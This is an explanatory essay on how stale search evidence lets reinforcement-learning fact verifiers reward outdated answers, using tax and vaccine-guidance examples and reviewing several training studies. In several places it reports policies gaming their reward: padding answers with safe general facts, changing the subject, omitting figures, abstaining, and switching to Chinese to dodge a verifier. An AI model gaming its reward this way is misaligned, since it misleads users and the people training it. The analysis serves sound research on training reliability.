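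The two sides also disagree on medical grounds. The administration argues in the order that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer country, and that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education instead of mandates. Its officials said that families who want the dropped vaccines would keep their access and insurance coverage. The AAP calls the changes arbitrary in its lawsuit, and critics object that the CDC skipped the scientific review that used to precede such changes. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota's Vaccine Integrity Project predicted more hospitalizations and preventable deaths. More than 200 organizations, including the American Medical Association, said they would ignore the January schedule, according to HealthDay's *Federal Judge Pauses Kennedy's Changes to Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026).

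Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reported that the government appealed only the order blocking the 13 panel members, not the suspension of the January schedule. At the hearing on October 6, the government's lawyer argued that the order kept the panel from meeting at all. The court's chief judge said the order did not explain why the law allowed the judge to block the appointees. The medical groups' lawyer defended the order as a protection for public health.

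If a claim names the body making a recommendation, a verifier can check it without settling the medical dispute. "The AAP recommends rotavirus vaccine for all children" and "the CDC schedule includes it" are separate claims that need their own evidence. "Rotavirus vaccine is officially recommended" doesn't specify whose recommendation counts, which can depend on where the family lives. For instance, California's health department follows the AAP, and each state sets its own vaccination requirements for school.

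News reports can appear to contradict each other even on a simple count. The Los Angeles Times reports that the January cut was from 17 diseases to 11, while HealthDay reports 18 to 11. The extra disease is probably COVID-19, which the CDC had already dropped from its general recommendations in 2025. A verifier that found only one of these articles might reject a claim based on the other.

For some questions, no authority has issued a statement. The FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna on August 5, 2026, for adults aged 50 and older. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that the CDC's panel has not voted on the vaccine because the court order left the panel without enough members and Kennedy has not seated replacements. The panel's recommendation that everyone aged six months and older get a flu shot still applies. A verifier should therefore reject both a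 claim that the panel advised against Moderna's vaccine and a claim that the panel's general flu recommendation requires private insurers to cover the new vaccine.

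## How old evidence becomes a reward

When a verifier uses the wrong version of a rule, the effect on training depends on the formula that turns its verdicts into a reward. One formula from 2025 gives credit for claims that the evidence supports, while another from the same year withholds credit if the evidence contradicts anything in the answer.

### A reward for supported claims

Chen and colleagues at Meta searched Google live, through a service called Serper, to score the answers the policy wrote during training. Their verifier split each answer into T claims and counted the F claims that the search results supported. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer scored

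F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μQ

The first term is roughly the answer's precision, the share of its claims that have support. The extra 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, but each further supported claim adds less than the one before. Q is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and quality.

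The last two terms are meant to block shortcuts. A policy can raise its precision by stating one safe fact instead of giving a detailed answer, and it can collect more supported facts by changing the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, a policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The Meta team trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 synthetic questions and tested it on six sets of questions that need long answers. The table gives the averages for different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

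| Version | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it padded its answers with true but general statements. The team therefore chose as its main model the version that uses the precision and quality terms but not the detail term.

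These tests could not have revealed a drift toward outdated answers. The team measured precision with VeriScore, which also searches Google, so an outdated claim that passed in training would probably have passed in testing too. Few training questions seem to have been time-sensitive anyway. The published examples include questions about how anti-reflective coatings work and why some materials conduct electricity better than others.

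### A reward for avoiding contradictions

Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used the binary reward described earlier, which is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one. The verifier, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reads each answer alongside eight passages.

Its instructions list wrong dates, statistics and quantities among the errors that should score 0. An answer may leave things out or add information that the passages don't mention, so "I don't know" scores 1. The prompt has a place for the search results, the question and the answer, but none for an as-of date. A verifier that follows it should treat $15,750 as a numerical error if the passages give $15,000.

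Training with the binary reward reduced the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. The Washington team also trained the same model with a reward based on VeriScore, which reduced the same shares to 40.6% and 42.3%. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward and to 53.9 with the binary reward. But this VeriScore reward apparently lacked the quality term that Meta had added to prevent such a decline.

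Much of the improvement came from the trained model saying less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time.

Later attempts to reproduce these gains had mixed results. Luo, Peng and colleagues (*Only Say What You Know*, 2026) trained several models with each kind of reward and scored them on a measure that combines precision with detail. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1 with the binary one. Qwen3-8B hardly changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and to 65.8 with the binary reward.

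Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated Meta's training with about a tenth of the steps in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the original. A run this short can't show what the full training would have achieved. If a reward barely changes a model, it also does little to spread outdated answers.

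### What each rule does with old and new pages

Meta's reward uses a support rule, and the Washington reward uses a contradiction rule. The table applies both rules to a question about the tax year 2025 deduction, asked after July 2025. The current claim is $15,750, and the outdated claim is $15,000.

| Pages found | Support rule, current claim | Support rule, outdated claim | Contradiction rule, current claim | Contradiction rule, outdated claim |
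|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the subject | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Old pages only | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Old and new pages | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| New pages only | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

If the index has no page that addresses either figure, both fail under the support rule and pass under the contradiction rule. Neither rule favors the current answer, but the support rule penalizes the policy for stating any figure, while the contradiction rule lets it state any figure without penalty.

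If the search finds only old pages, which support $15,000 and contradict $15,750, both rules pass the outdated claim and fail the current one. This is the only row in which the wrong answer earns a higher reward than the right one.

When the search returns a mixture of pages, some support each figure and others contradict it. VeriScore's support rule counts such claims as unsupported, so both figures fail. Both also fail under the contradiction rule, which rejects a claim if even one page conflicts with it.

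Verifiers may not apply the contradiction rule so strictly. The Washington prompt has no instructions for passages that disagree, and a verifier might go with the majority or with the first page it reads. The current claim could then pass or fail depending on the mix of pages and their order.

With only new pages, both rules work as intended because the pages support $15,750 and contradict $15,000. But for an as-of date in April 2025, both rules would fail $15,000, the right answer for that date.

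The two rules differ only when the index has nothing on a claim, so a developer who switches from one to the other gains no protection against old pages.

Support-rule verifiers also make mistakes unrelated to the age of the pages. In the study by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts against the search results. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. So VeriScore can reject a current claim even when the right page is among the results. The researchers judged each claim only by the retrieved text, so they would have counted the acceptance of an outdated claim as correct if an outdated page supported it.

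### What one false rejection costs

Suppose an answer contains 20 true claims, including the $15,750 deduction, and the verifier wrongly rejects the deduction claim. Meta's precision term falls from 20/21 (0.952) to 19/21 (0.905), while the binary reward falls from 1 to 0.

A false rejection lowers the binary reward less on average if the answer is likely to fail for other reasons. If each of the other 19 claims independently has a 95% chance of passing, 38% of answers would otherwise score 1, so the false rejection lowers the reward by 0.38 on average. If the chance is 80%, the average reduction is only about 0.01, because nearly all the answers would score 0 anyway.

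Short answers lose more under Meta's formula. If the answer gives only the deduction, the precision term falls from 1/2 to 0. Many professional questions ask for a single figure, dose or deadline, and the 20-claim example understates the loss for answers to them.

The training method also affects how much a difference in reward matters. Suppose half the answers to a question give the current figure, $15,750, half give the old one, $15,000, and a verifier with old pages rejects only the current figure. Meta's program subtracts the group's average from each score, which leaves the 20-claim answers at +0.024 or −0.024. The Washington program subtracts the average and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread, which gives +1 and −1. The same division would turn Meta's small differences into +1 and −1 too. The precision term therefore reduces the effect of a false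 rejection only if the training method preserves the size of the differences.

A policy can also avoid the loss by leaving the figure out. With 19 supported claims and no mention of the deduction, Meta's precision term is 19/20, or 0.950. Adding the current figure raises the term to 0.952 if the verifier accepts it and lowers it to 0.905 if not. Stating the figure raises the expected precision term only if the verifier accepts it more than 95% of the time.

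When λ is zero, adding a claim raises the expected precision term if the claim's chance of acceptance is higher than the term's value without it. The incentive to omit uncertain claims is therefore stronger when an answer has fewer unsupported claims. The quality term may offset this incentive if the judge detects the omission.

Under the binary reward, an answer that states the figure never scores higher than one that omits it, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model has to keep the answers informative. When the Washington team set that penalty too low in one experiment, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers.

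Meta's quality term could also add a bias toward old guidance, though the team did not test for one. During training, the judge is the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, which writes its own answer and then compares it with the policy's. It could not have learned a figure that Congress set in July 2025. With μ at 0.1, losing the comparison lowers the reward about twice as much as one rejected claim does in the 20-claim answer. In a long answer, though, a single figure may not change the result of the comparison.

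### How an evidence cache can favor old answers

To build its evidence cache, the Washington team took questions from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose recorded replies contained checkable facts. For each question, it searched Google using the "ground-truth response" (the paper's term, probably meaning the chatbot's recorded reply) and saved up to ten pages. It dropped any question with fewer than three pages. During training, a word-matching program picked the passages most relevant to each new answer, but only from the pages saved for that question.

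The team acknowledged that the cache might miss some information, but expected relevant pages to reveal most errors. That expectation is reasonable for settled facts. The team did not test the cache on facts that change, so the effects described below are inferences from its design.

The team fetched the pages only once, so the saved copies age during training and can't include a later rule. In Meta's live search, an answer that gives $15,750 can also lead to a query containing that number, which should help find a new page, whereas in the cache the number can only help select passages from pages already saved.

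Using an existing reply as the basis for a search can fill even a new cache with old pages. Suppose someone asked a chatbot in early 2024 for a single filer's standard deduction, and it gave that year's figure, $14,600. A search based on this reply in September 2025 would favor pages containing $14,600, even though pages with the 2025 figure, $15,750, were already online. If the policy then answered $15,750, the verifier would probably find that the answer contradicted the cached pages, and the policy would lose the reward.

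The three-page minimum would exclude questions about some new rules but keep questions about revised ones, which have far more outdated pages. When a law creates a deduction, there may be only one or two pages about it in the first days, so a question about it would drop out of the training set. A question about the standard deduction would stay in, because years of old pages easily meet the minimum.

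Dropping a question does no direct harm, since the policy gets neither a correct nor an incorrect reward for it. But the policy loses a chance to be rewarded for current information.

The size of these effects depends on how many WildChat questions concern rules that have changed, which may be few. Developers could measure the effects by saving each page's fetch date, rerunning the searches for questions whose answers have changed, and counting how many rewards reverse.

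### Evidence in newer training systems

Training systems published in 2026 use live search, stored results and fixed collections of documents, sometimes in combination. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026), a medical language model, is the closest of these to professional guidance. Its verifier searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. The reward penalizes uncertain claims as much as refuted ones, so it is a support rule.

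The Baichuan team argues that live search keeps the verifier aligned with the latest evidence. But searching for thousands of claims in every round of training would have been too slow and expensive, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them when the same claim comes up again. Late in training, about 80% of claims matched a stored verdict, and the system made about 85% fewer searches.

A verifier that reuses a stored page reads it again and may notice a date or a warning, but reusing a stored verdict skips that step. If the system had accepted a claim that a particular estrogen patch has a boxed warning about breast cancer, it could have kept accepting the claim after the FDA approved a new label. The team describes no expiry rule for the cache.

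The system also reuses a verdict when a new claim appears to mean the same thing as an earlier one but is worded differently. The team admits that the system may treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. If a dose has been revised, the system could pass the outdated claim because the current one passed, or fail the current claim because the outdated one failed.

The team relies on a later step to reduce such errors. That step groups similar claims and gives more weight to those central to the answer, but it doesn't search again to check whether two doses differ.

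*Baichuan-M3* applies the factual penalty almost in full when an answer scores above 0.95 on separate medical criteria, and hardly at all when it scores below 0.75. The model can therefore learn medical reasoning before the penalty becomes large, but a false rejection lowers the reward most for answers that are otherwise best.

The training cut the model's refuted claims from 4.7% to 2.5% and uncertain ones from 3.6% to 2.1%, with a small loss on HealthBench, a medical test (66.2 to 65.1). The team used live search instead of stored verdicts for this evaluation, so outdated verdicts from training would not automatically have carried over. The results don't separate out claims about guidance that had changed.

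Old evidence can also enter training without a reward. Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to label the steps in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's answers to remove or tone down content from unreliable steps, and the model trained on the results. If VeriScore's search had returned only old pages, a current figure could have disappeared from the training text.

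*MARCH* (2026) trains several models to check one another and rewards answers that stick strictly to the retrieved documents, so those answers can be only as current as the documents.

*REDSearcher* (2026) trains models to search and doesn't directly reward factual claims, but it shows why developers store evidence. Live search was expensive and often failed, so its developers built an offline copy from Wikipedia and saved web results. They included the pages they had found while writing the training questions so that every question could be answered. A model in this environment can practice finding an answer that was right when the developers saved the pages, but it can't discover that the answer has changed since.

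Fixed collections also lack evidence for many true claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against a 2023 copy of Wikipedia instead of the web, it supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Precision fell by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and the models' ranking changed. Another method they tested, KnowRL, looks up Wikipedia pages by title to calculate part of its reward, so it has nothing to check against when an open-ended question has no matching title.

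The Meta, Washington and Baichuan reward formulas don't include document dates, so they give the same reward whether the supporting page is from last week or from before the rule changed. A verifier may still see a date in a search snippet or in the page's text.

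## Why a mostly accurate verifier can still train the wrong answer

A verifier that errs at random may reject a right answer in one group and accept it in the next. Over many groups, right answers still earn more reward than wrong ones, so the policy improves, but more slowly. Errors caused by old pages don't average out. Every time a question about the 2025 standard deduction comes up, those pages support the outdated figure of $15,000 over the correct $15,750, so further training reinforces the wrong answer.

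In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the content of the answer. They compared them on arithmetic problems, where a program can always compute the true result. Random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers mostly delayed learning, while systematic acceptance of wrong answers could make it stall or collapse.

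In one of their tests, the verifier accepted wrong results within a margin above or below the true one, and learning stalled. The researchers then kept only the upper or only the lower half of the margin. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed it steadily in one direction.

False rejections did less harm partly because the model being trained could avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. A model that gives the current deduction can't avoid rejection by switching languages, because its figure would still contradict the old pages.

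### The threshold at zero

Youden's index, written J, measures how well a verifier separates right answers from wrong ones:

J = share of right answers rewarded − share of wrong answers rewarded

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that tosses a coin has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a right one.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how J affects training that compares answers within a group. In this model, the policy moves toward right answers when J is above 0 and toward wrong answers when J is below 0. When J is 0, it drifts without direction.

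The derivation starts with a single question. Let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. On average, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average from every reward leaves that gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. An answer's reward after these two steps is called its advantage. For small training steps, p then changes at the rate

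dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the steps. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. The last two factors are tiny when p is close to 0 or 1, since a policy that nearly always gives the same answer seldom produces a group with both answers to compare.

According to this equation, a noisy verifier with a positive J eventually trains the policy as well as a perfect one, but takes longer. The equation describes the average over many groups. It assumes that the verifier treats all right answers to the question alike and all wrong ones alike, and that nothing pulls the policy back toward the starting model.

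Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, on 10,239 problems whose solutions a computer could test, sampling eight programs per problem. They flipped some of the test results at random, at chosen rates, and turned off the penalty for drifting. Each run went through the problems twice, and they repeated each setting five times. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

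| J | Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The effect of training clearly changed direction at a J of zero. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although overlong programs, which automatically scored zero, may have contributed. The runs were too short to test whether a model trained with a noisy verifier eventually catches up with one trained with a perfect verifier. J alone didn't determine the outcome, since the two settings with a J of 0.3 gave different results, and false acceptances did more harm than false rejections.

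### A good average with a bad group inside it

The equation applies to one question at a time, but developers usually measure a verifier's accuracy over a whole test set. The illustrative numbers below assume that 5% of claims have changed and that the verifier's evidence on those claims is mostly old.

| Claims | Share of claims | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
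| Unchanged | 95% | 95% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Changed | 5% | 25% (current) | 85% (outdated) | −0.60 |
| All | 100% | 91.5% | 13.75% | 0.78 |

On a test set where half the answers were right, this verifier would judge 89% of all answers correctly, close to the 91% that FactSearch achieved on its own test. A developer who saw an overall J of 0.78 would expect training to work, and for 95% of the claims it should. But on the changed claims, the verifier pushes the policy toward the outdated answer. With these rates, overall J would turn negative only if changed claims made up more than 59% of the total, so the developer could not detect the problem from overall J at any realistic share.

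*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) reports that one program for checking math answers accepted 16% of answers that were off by one. The program tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted none of these answers when the right answer was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The 16% was an average across both groups, and a different mix of problems would have given a different figure.

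The −0.60 is an average over questions. A verifier with a fixed set of pages will tend to give the same verdict on the same figure each time. The 25% and 85% could therefore mean that only the current answer passes on 15% of changed questions, only the outdated one passes on 75%, and both pass on 10%. Training would push the policy toward the current answer on the 15%, toward the outdated answer on the 75%, and toward neither on the remaining 10%.

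### One training step

Suppose the policy responds eight times to a question whose answer has changed, giving the current answer four times and the outdated one four times. The verifier rewards one of the current answers and three of the outdated ones.

| Answers | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, accepted | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Current, rejected | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Outdated, accepted | 3 | 1 | +1 |
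| Outdated, rejected | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each rejected one has an advantage of −1. The average advantage is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for the current answers and (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 for the outdated ones, so this step makes the outdated answer more likely. The gap of −1 between these averages matches the formula, since J within this group is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives −1.

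An unusual group could favor the current answer instead. If the verifier's errors on separate answers were independent, with the illustrative rates of 25% and 85%, about 95% of such evenly split groups would favor the outdated answer, about 1% would favor the current one, and the rest would tie.

### Recovery after the index catches up

Once the verifier finds the new pages, J on these claims becomes positive and training favors the current answer again. But the policy can learn from that answer only when it gives it. If the answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the chance that a group of eight contains it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every answer is outdated and scores 0, so the policy learns nothing about the figure.

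At that rate, the question would have to come up about 13 times before the current answer appeared in a group. In a run that went through its questions three times, the answer would have only a 21% chance of appearing at all. When it does appear, it is strongly reinforced, because one rewarded answer among eight has an advantage of about +2.6, compared with +1 in an evenly split group.

The equation in *Rate or Fate?* implies that, with a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers takes about 2.7 times as long to climb from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%. The fall would have slowed in the same range, though. If the verifier had always been wrong before the update and was always right afterward, the fall from 50% to 1% and the climb back would take equally long. Recovery needs about as much training on the question as the damage did, and a developer may not plan to repeat that training.

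The current answer can also be rare from the start. If Congress changed a figure after the policy's training text ended, the policy might almost never produce the new one, even if the verifier makes no errors. Rad and colleagues point out that an answer with zero probability stays at zero, because this kind of training can only reweight answers the policy already gives.

An occasional accurate check can help. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and a correct one. Using the correct one every tenth step was enough to make most of the stalled runs improve again, but a collapsing run needed it every second step.

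### Do changed claims really train separately?

The calculation treats each question as if it had its own policy, but all questions share the same model parameters, so training on one affects the others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that looks like a counterexample. Researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the mathematics training questions, so J on those questions was as bad as it could be. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

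The likely reason is that math problems share methods, so a policy that learns to reason properly on the other 60% of questions also gets better at the 40% with reversed rewards. But learning the right capital gains rate doesn't teach a policy that Congress raised the standard deduction to $15,750. We shouldn't expect the same tolerance of reversed rewards when the answers are isolated facts, though shared parameters could spread a general preference for older or newer answers.

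In the closest experiment to training on outdated answers, Zhu and Kang (2026, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*) trained a math model on answer keys made from its own earlier mistakes. An outdated figure is similar because the policy has often already learned it, so the reward reinforces an existing error. With every key wrong, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys. It also received far more reward, because it was already inclined to give the answers the keys marked correct.

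When only 10% of the keys were wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. That fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that errors tied to particular questions reduce accuracy gradually or by a bounded amount. But these are average scores on other problems, and a policy could lose little on average while getting nearly every changed claim wrong.

The two-answer calculation also leaves out the option of giving no figure. Some reward designs make this option attractive, and the policy might then stop stating the deduction instead of reverting to $15,000.

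The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the harm. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty and a negative J, the policy settles somewhere between its starting point and always being wrong. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) calculate the final odds of a right answer as the starting odds multiplied by e^(J/(βσ)), where β is the weight of the penalty. They assume a positive J, but the algebra also works for a negative one.

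With the illustrative rates above and β at 1, a policy that starts at 50% on every question settles at about 95% right answers on unchanged claims and about 21% current answers on changed ones. If β is 0.5, current answers fall to about 4%, and at 0.2 they almost disappear. The penalty therefore has to be fairly strong to preserve the current answer, and it can't make the policy better than it started while J is negative.

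### Why noise corrections don't solve it

Two methods published in October 2025 adjust training for a verifier's known error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

(r − share of wrong answers rewarded) / J

If the error rates are right, the corrected reward equals the true one on average. A second version needs only the false rejection rate and was more stable. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula and also correct the standard deviation. Both teams had to change the usual normalization because it would cancel the correction.

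The methods work on the errors they were designed for. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers to estimate the false rejection rate, and average scores on six math tests were 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with uncorrected rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.7 points on grade-school math.

Correcting rewards with the verifier's overall error rates gives the wrong result on changed claims. With a J of 0.78 and 13.75% of wrong answers rewarded, the correction raises the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to 1.11 and lowers the reward for a rejected one from 0 to −0.18. The accepted answer is usually the outdated one, so the correction widens its lead from 1 to 1.29.

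Using rates measured only on the changed claims would reverse the signal. An accepted answer would get −0.25 and a rejected one +1.42, so current answers would average 1 and outdated ones 0. But both methods assume that J is positive, and a developer would first have to know which claims had changed.

Cai and colleagues tested error rates that varied with the format of the answer, and their corrections still helped a great deal. But J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others, so correct answers earned more reward on average than wrong ones in every format.

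The rates are also hard to measure. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong answers in their calibration set by changing numbers in right ones. For the deduction, this method might produce $15,790, which a verifier with old pages would reject. The calibration would miss $15,000, the one wrong figure those pages support.

Zhu and Kang tested the version that needs only the false rejection rate, using data in which half the answer keys were wrong. It did no better than ordinary training and stayed at least 3 points below training on correct keys.

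## What the trained model learns about recency

When a verifier with old pages accepts $15,000 and rejects $15,750, training makes $15,000 more likely. But several habits can earn the same reward. The table shows how five short answers to the question about the 2025 deduction would score if the verifier found only old pages. Meta's precision term represents the support rule, and the binary reward represents the contradiction rule.

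| Answer | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|
| "$15,000" | 1/2 | 1 |
| "$15,750" | 0 | 0 |
| "The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation" | 1/2 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |
| "$15,000 until July 4, 2025, and $15,750 since" | 1/3 | 0 |

An answer that gives only the current figure gets the lowest score under both rules, so the policy scores at least as well with almost any other habit.

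### Six possible lessons

The narrowest thing the model could learn is that the 2025 deduction is $15,000, an answer that both rules reward. A model that learned only this would give outdated answers to questions from its training, but it would answer other questions about changed facts as accurately as before.

A policy might instead learn to prefer long-established figures in general, which both rules also reward. When a fact hasn't changed, the long-established figure is also the current one, so this preference leads to a penalty only when a fact has changed and the verifier has found the new pages. A sign that the policy had learned this preference would be outdated answers to questions that never came up in training, including some it used to get right.

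Leaving out dates and numbers is safe under both rules, because an old page can contradict little in a vague answer. A researcher could detect this by counting the figures and dates in each answer. If the model is doing this, the count would fall in answers about tax and drug doses but not in answers about the boiling point of water.

Abstaining increases the policy's reward only under the contradiction rule. A policy should abstain when it can't know the answer, so the warning sign is abstaining on questions about changed facts that it previously answered correctly.

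The policy could also state the old and new figures together. While the search index has only old pages, the support rule scores this answer above the new figure alone but below the old figure alone, and a strict contradiction rule rejects it. Once new pages appear, a verifier that checks dates carefully could accept both figures under either rule. Questions about particular dates would show whether the policy has learned when the figure changed. If it has, it should give $15,000 for March 2025 and $15,750 for August, while a policy that only hedges would give both figures each time.

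A policy that searches before it answers can learn to repeat the top results, which is a good way to pass under both rules if the verifier uses the same search engine. A test could rank the current official page fifth, below four old articles, and record whether the policy opens it. The policy might also learn to ignore its own searches. Training favors memory if an attempt that searches finds and reports $15,750 but loses the reward, while an attempt that relies on memory reports $15,000 and earns it.

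Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, training agents to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacked supporting articles for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. One agent still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, probably from memory. On 866 of them, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others, so about 10% of the training questions may have rewarded lucky guesses instead of good searches. Agents trained on the incomplete copy scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained with the missing articles restored. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions, the gap shrank to about a point or less. The documents were missing rather than outdated, and the reference answers didn't depend on them.

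### How far a lesson spreads

It matters a great deal whether a policy learns about one fact or picks up a general habit, because a developer can list the questions used in training but not every fact the habit might affect.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that had learned only from puzzle games. A key opens a normal locked chest four times in five, but a few chests have a changed lock that only another tool, such as a hammer, can open. The player can't see whether the lock has changed, so a failure could be bad luck or a sign of change.

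Reinforcement learning made the models more likely to choose whichever option earned more reward. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, one failure isn't enough reason to switch tools, and the probability of switching fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, switching is the better choice, and the probability rose from 56% to 77%. By analogy, a policy that now alternates between $15,000 and $15,750 would probably settle on the figure that earns more reward.

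The researchers then made early switching rare in the games. Of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch for none of the nine rules tested in 138, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the other tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit from its successes on the other rules. When switching was rarer still, the model did not learn it in any run, and training reduced its small initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

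The rewards in these games were accurate and the rules all shared one pattern, which makes a general habit easy to learn. Tax figures and drug warnings have less in common, but the pattern "give the older of the two figures" would still fit many of the rewards from a verifier that relies on old pages.

Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, can make the model give outdated answers to questions outside its training set. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on 5,000 questions with the answers that were right in a particular year, without stating the year. They then tested it on 9,000 questions drawn from other Wikipedia pages. Training on answers from 2022 raised the largest model's score against the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.9 on a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap. Training on answers from 2010 raised the score against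 that year's answers to as much as 2.8 times its original level. The model had learned which year's knowledge to use rather than memorizing the test answers.

The researchers also trained the model on Natural Questions, an older general question set, and the model's answers shifted toward 2017. They suspect the set's creators relied on information from around that time. No one had chosen 2017 as a target, so a model can pick up an old date as a side effect of training. Training on answers from random years did not shift the model toward a recent date.

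A verifier that uses old pages would influence the model less than fine-tuning would, because its pages come from different years and affect only the minority of questions whose answers have changed. A reward also only ranks answers the model has already produced, whereas fine-tuning supplies the answer.

Models may be especially prone to losing recently learned facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, on models that had just learned new facts from text. The test also covered the old facts, which were still correct for earlier periods. Standard preference training lowered the overall score to 0.738. Most of the pairs differed only in style, but the training still reduced the probability the models gave to the newly learned facts. A corrected version reached 0.982 and raised the score on old facts with a stated period from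 0.782 to 0.954. So a model can keep both answers and match each to its period, but training doesn't automatically produce this result.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence against a single "sense of time" that rewards could shift backward. The researchers measured the year a model treats as current by asking it directly and by finding the year at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will" after a phrase such as "In 2024 there". They then fine-tuned a small model on eight versions of its training data, each with all the years shifted by a fixed amount. The stated year came within one year of the target in all eight cases, but the year implied by the model's verbs matched the target in only one and came within three years in two others.

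A trained model could state today's date correctly and still answer as if the date were several years earlier. Rewards might also change how it answers tax questions without changing how it uses dates elsewhere.

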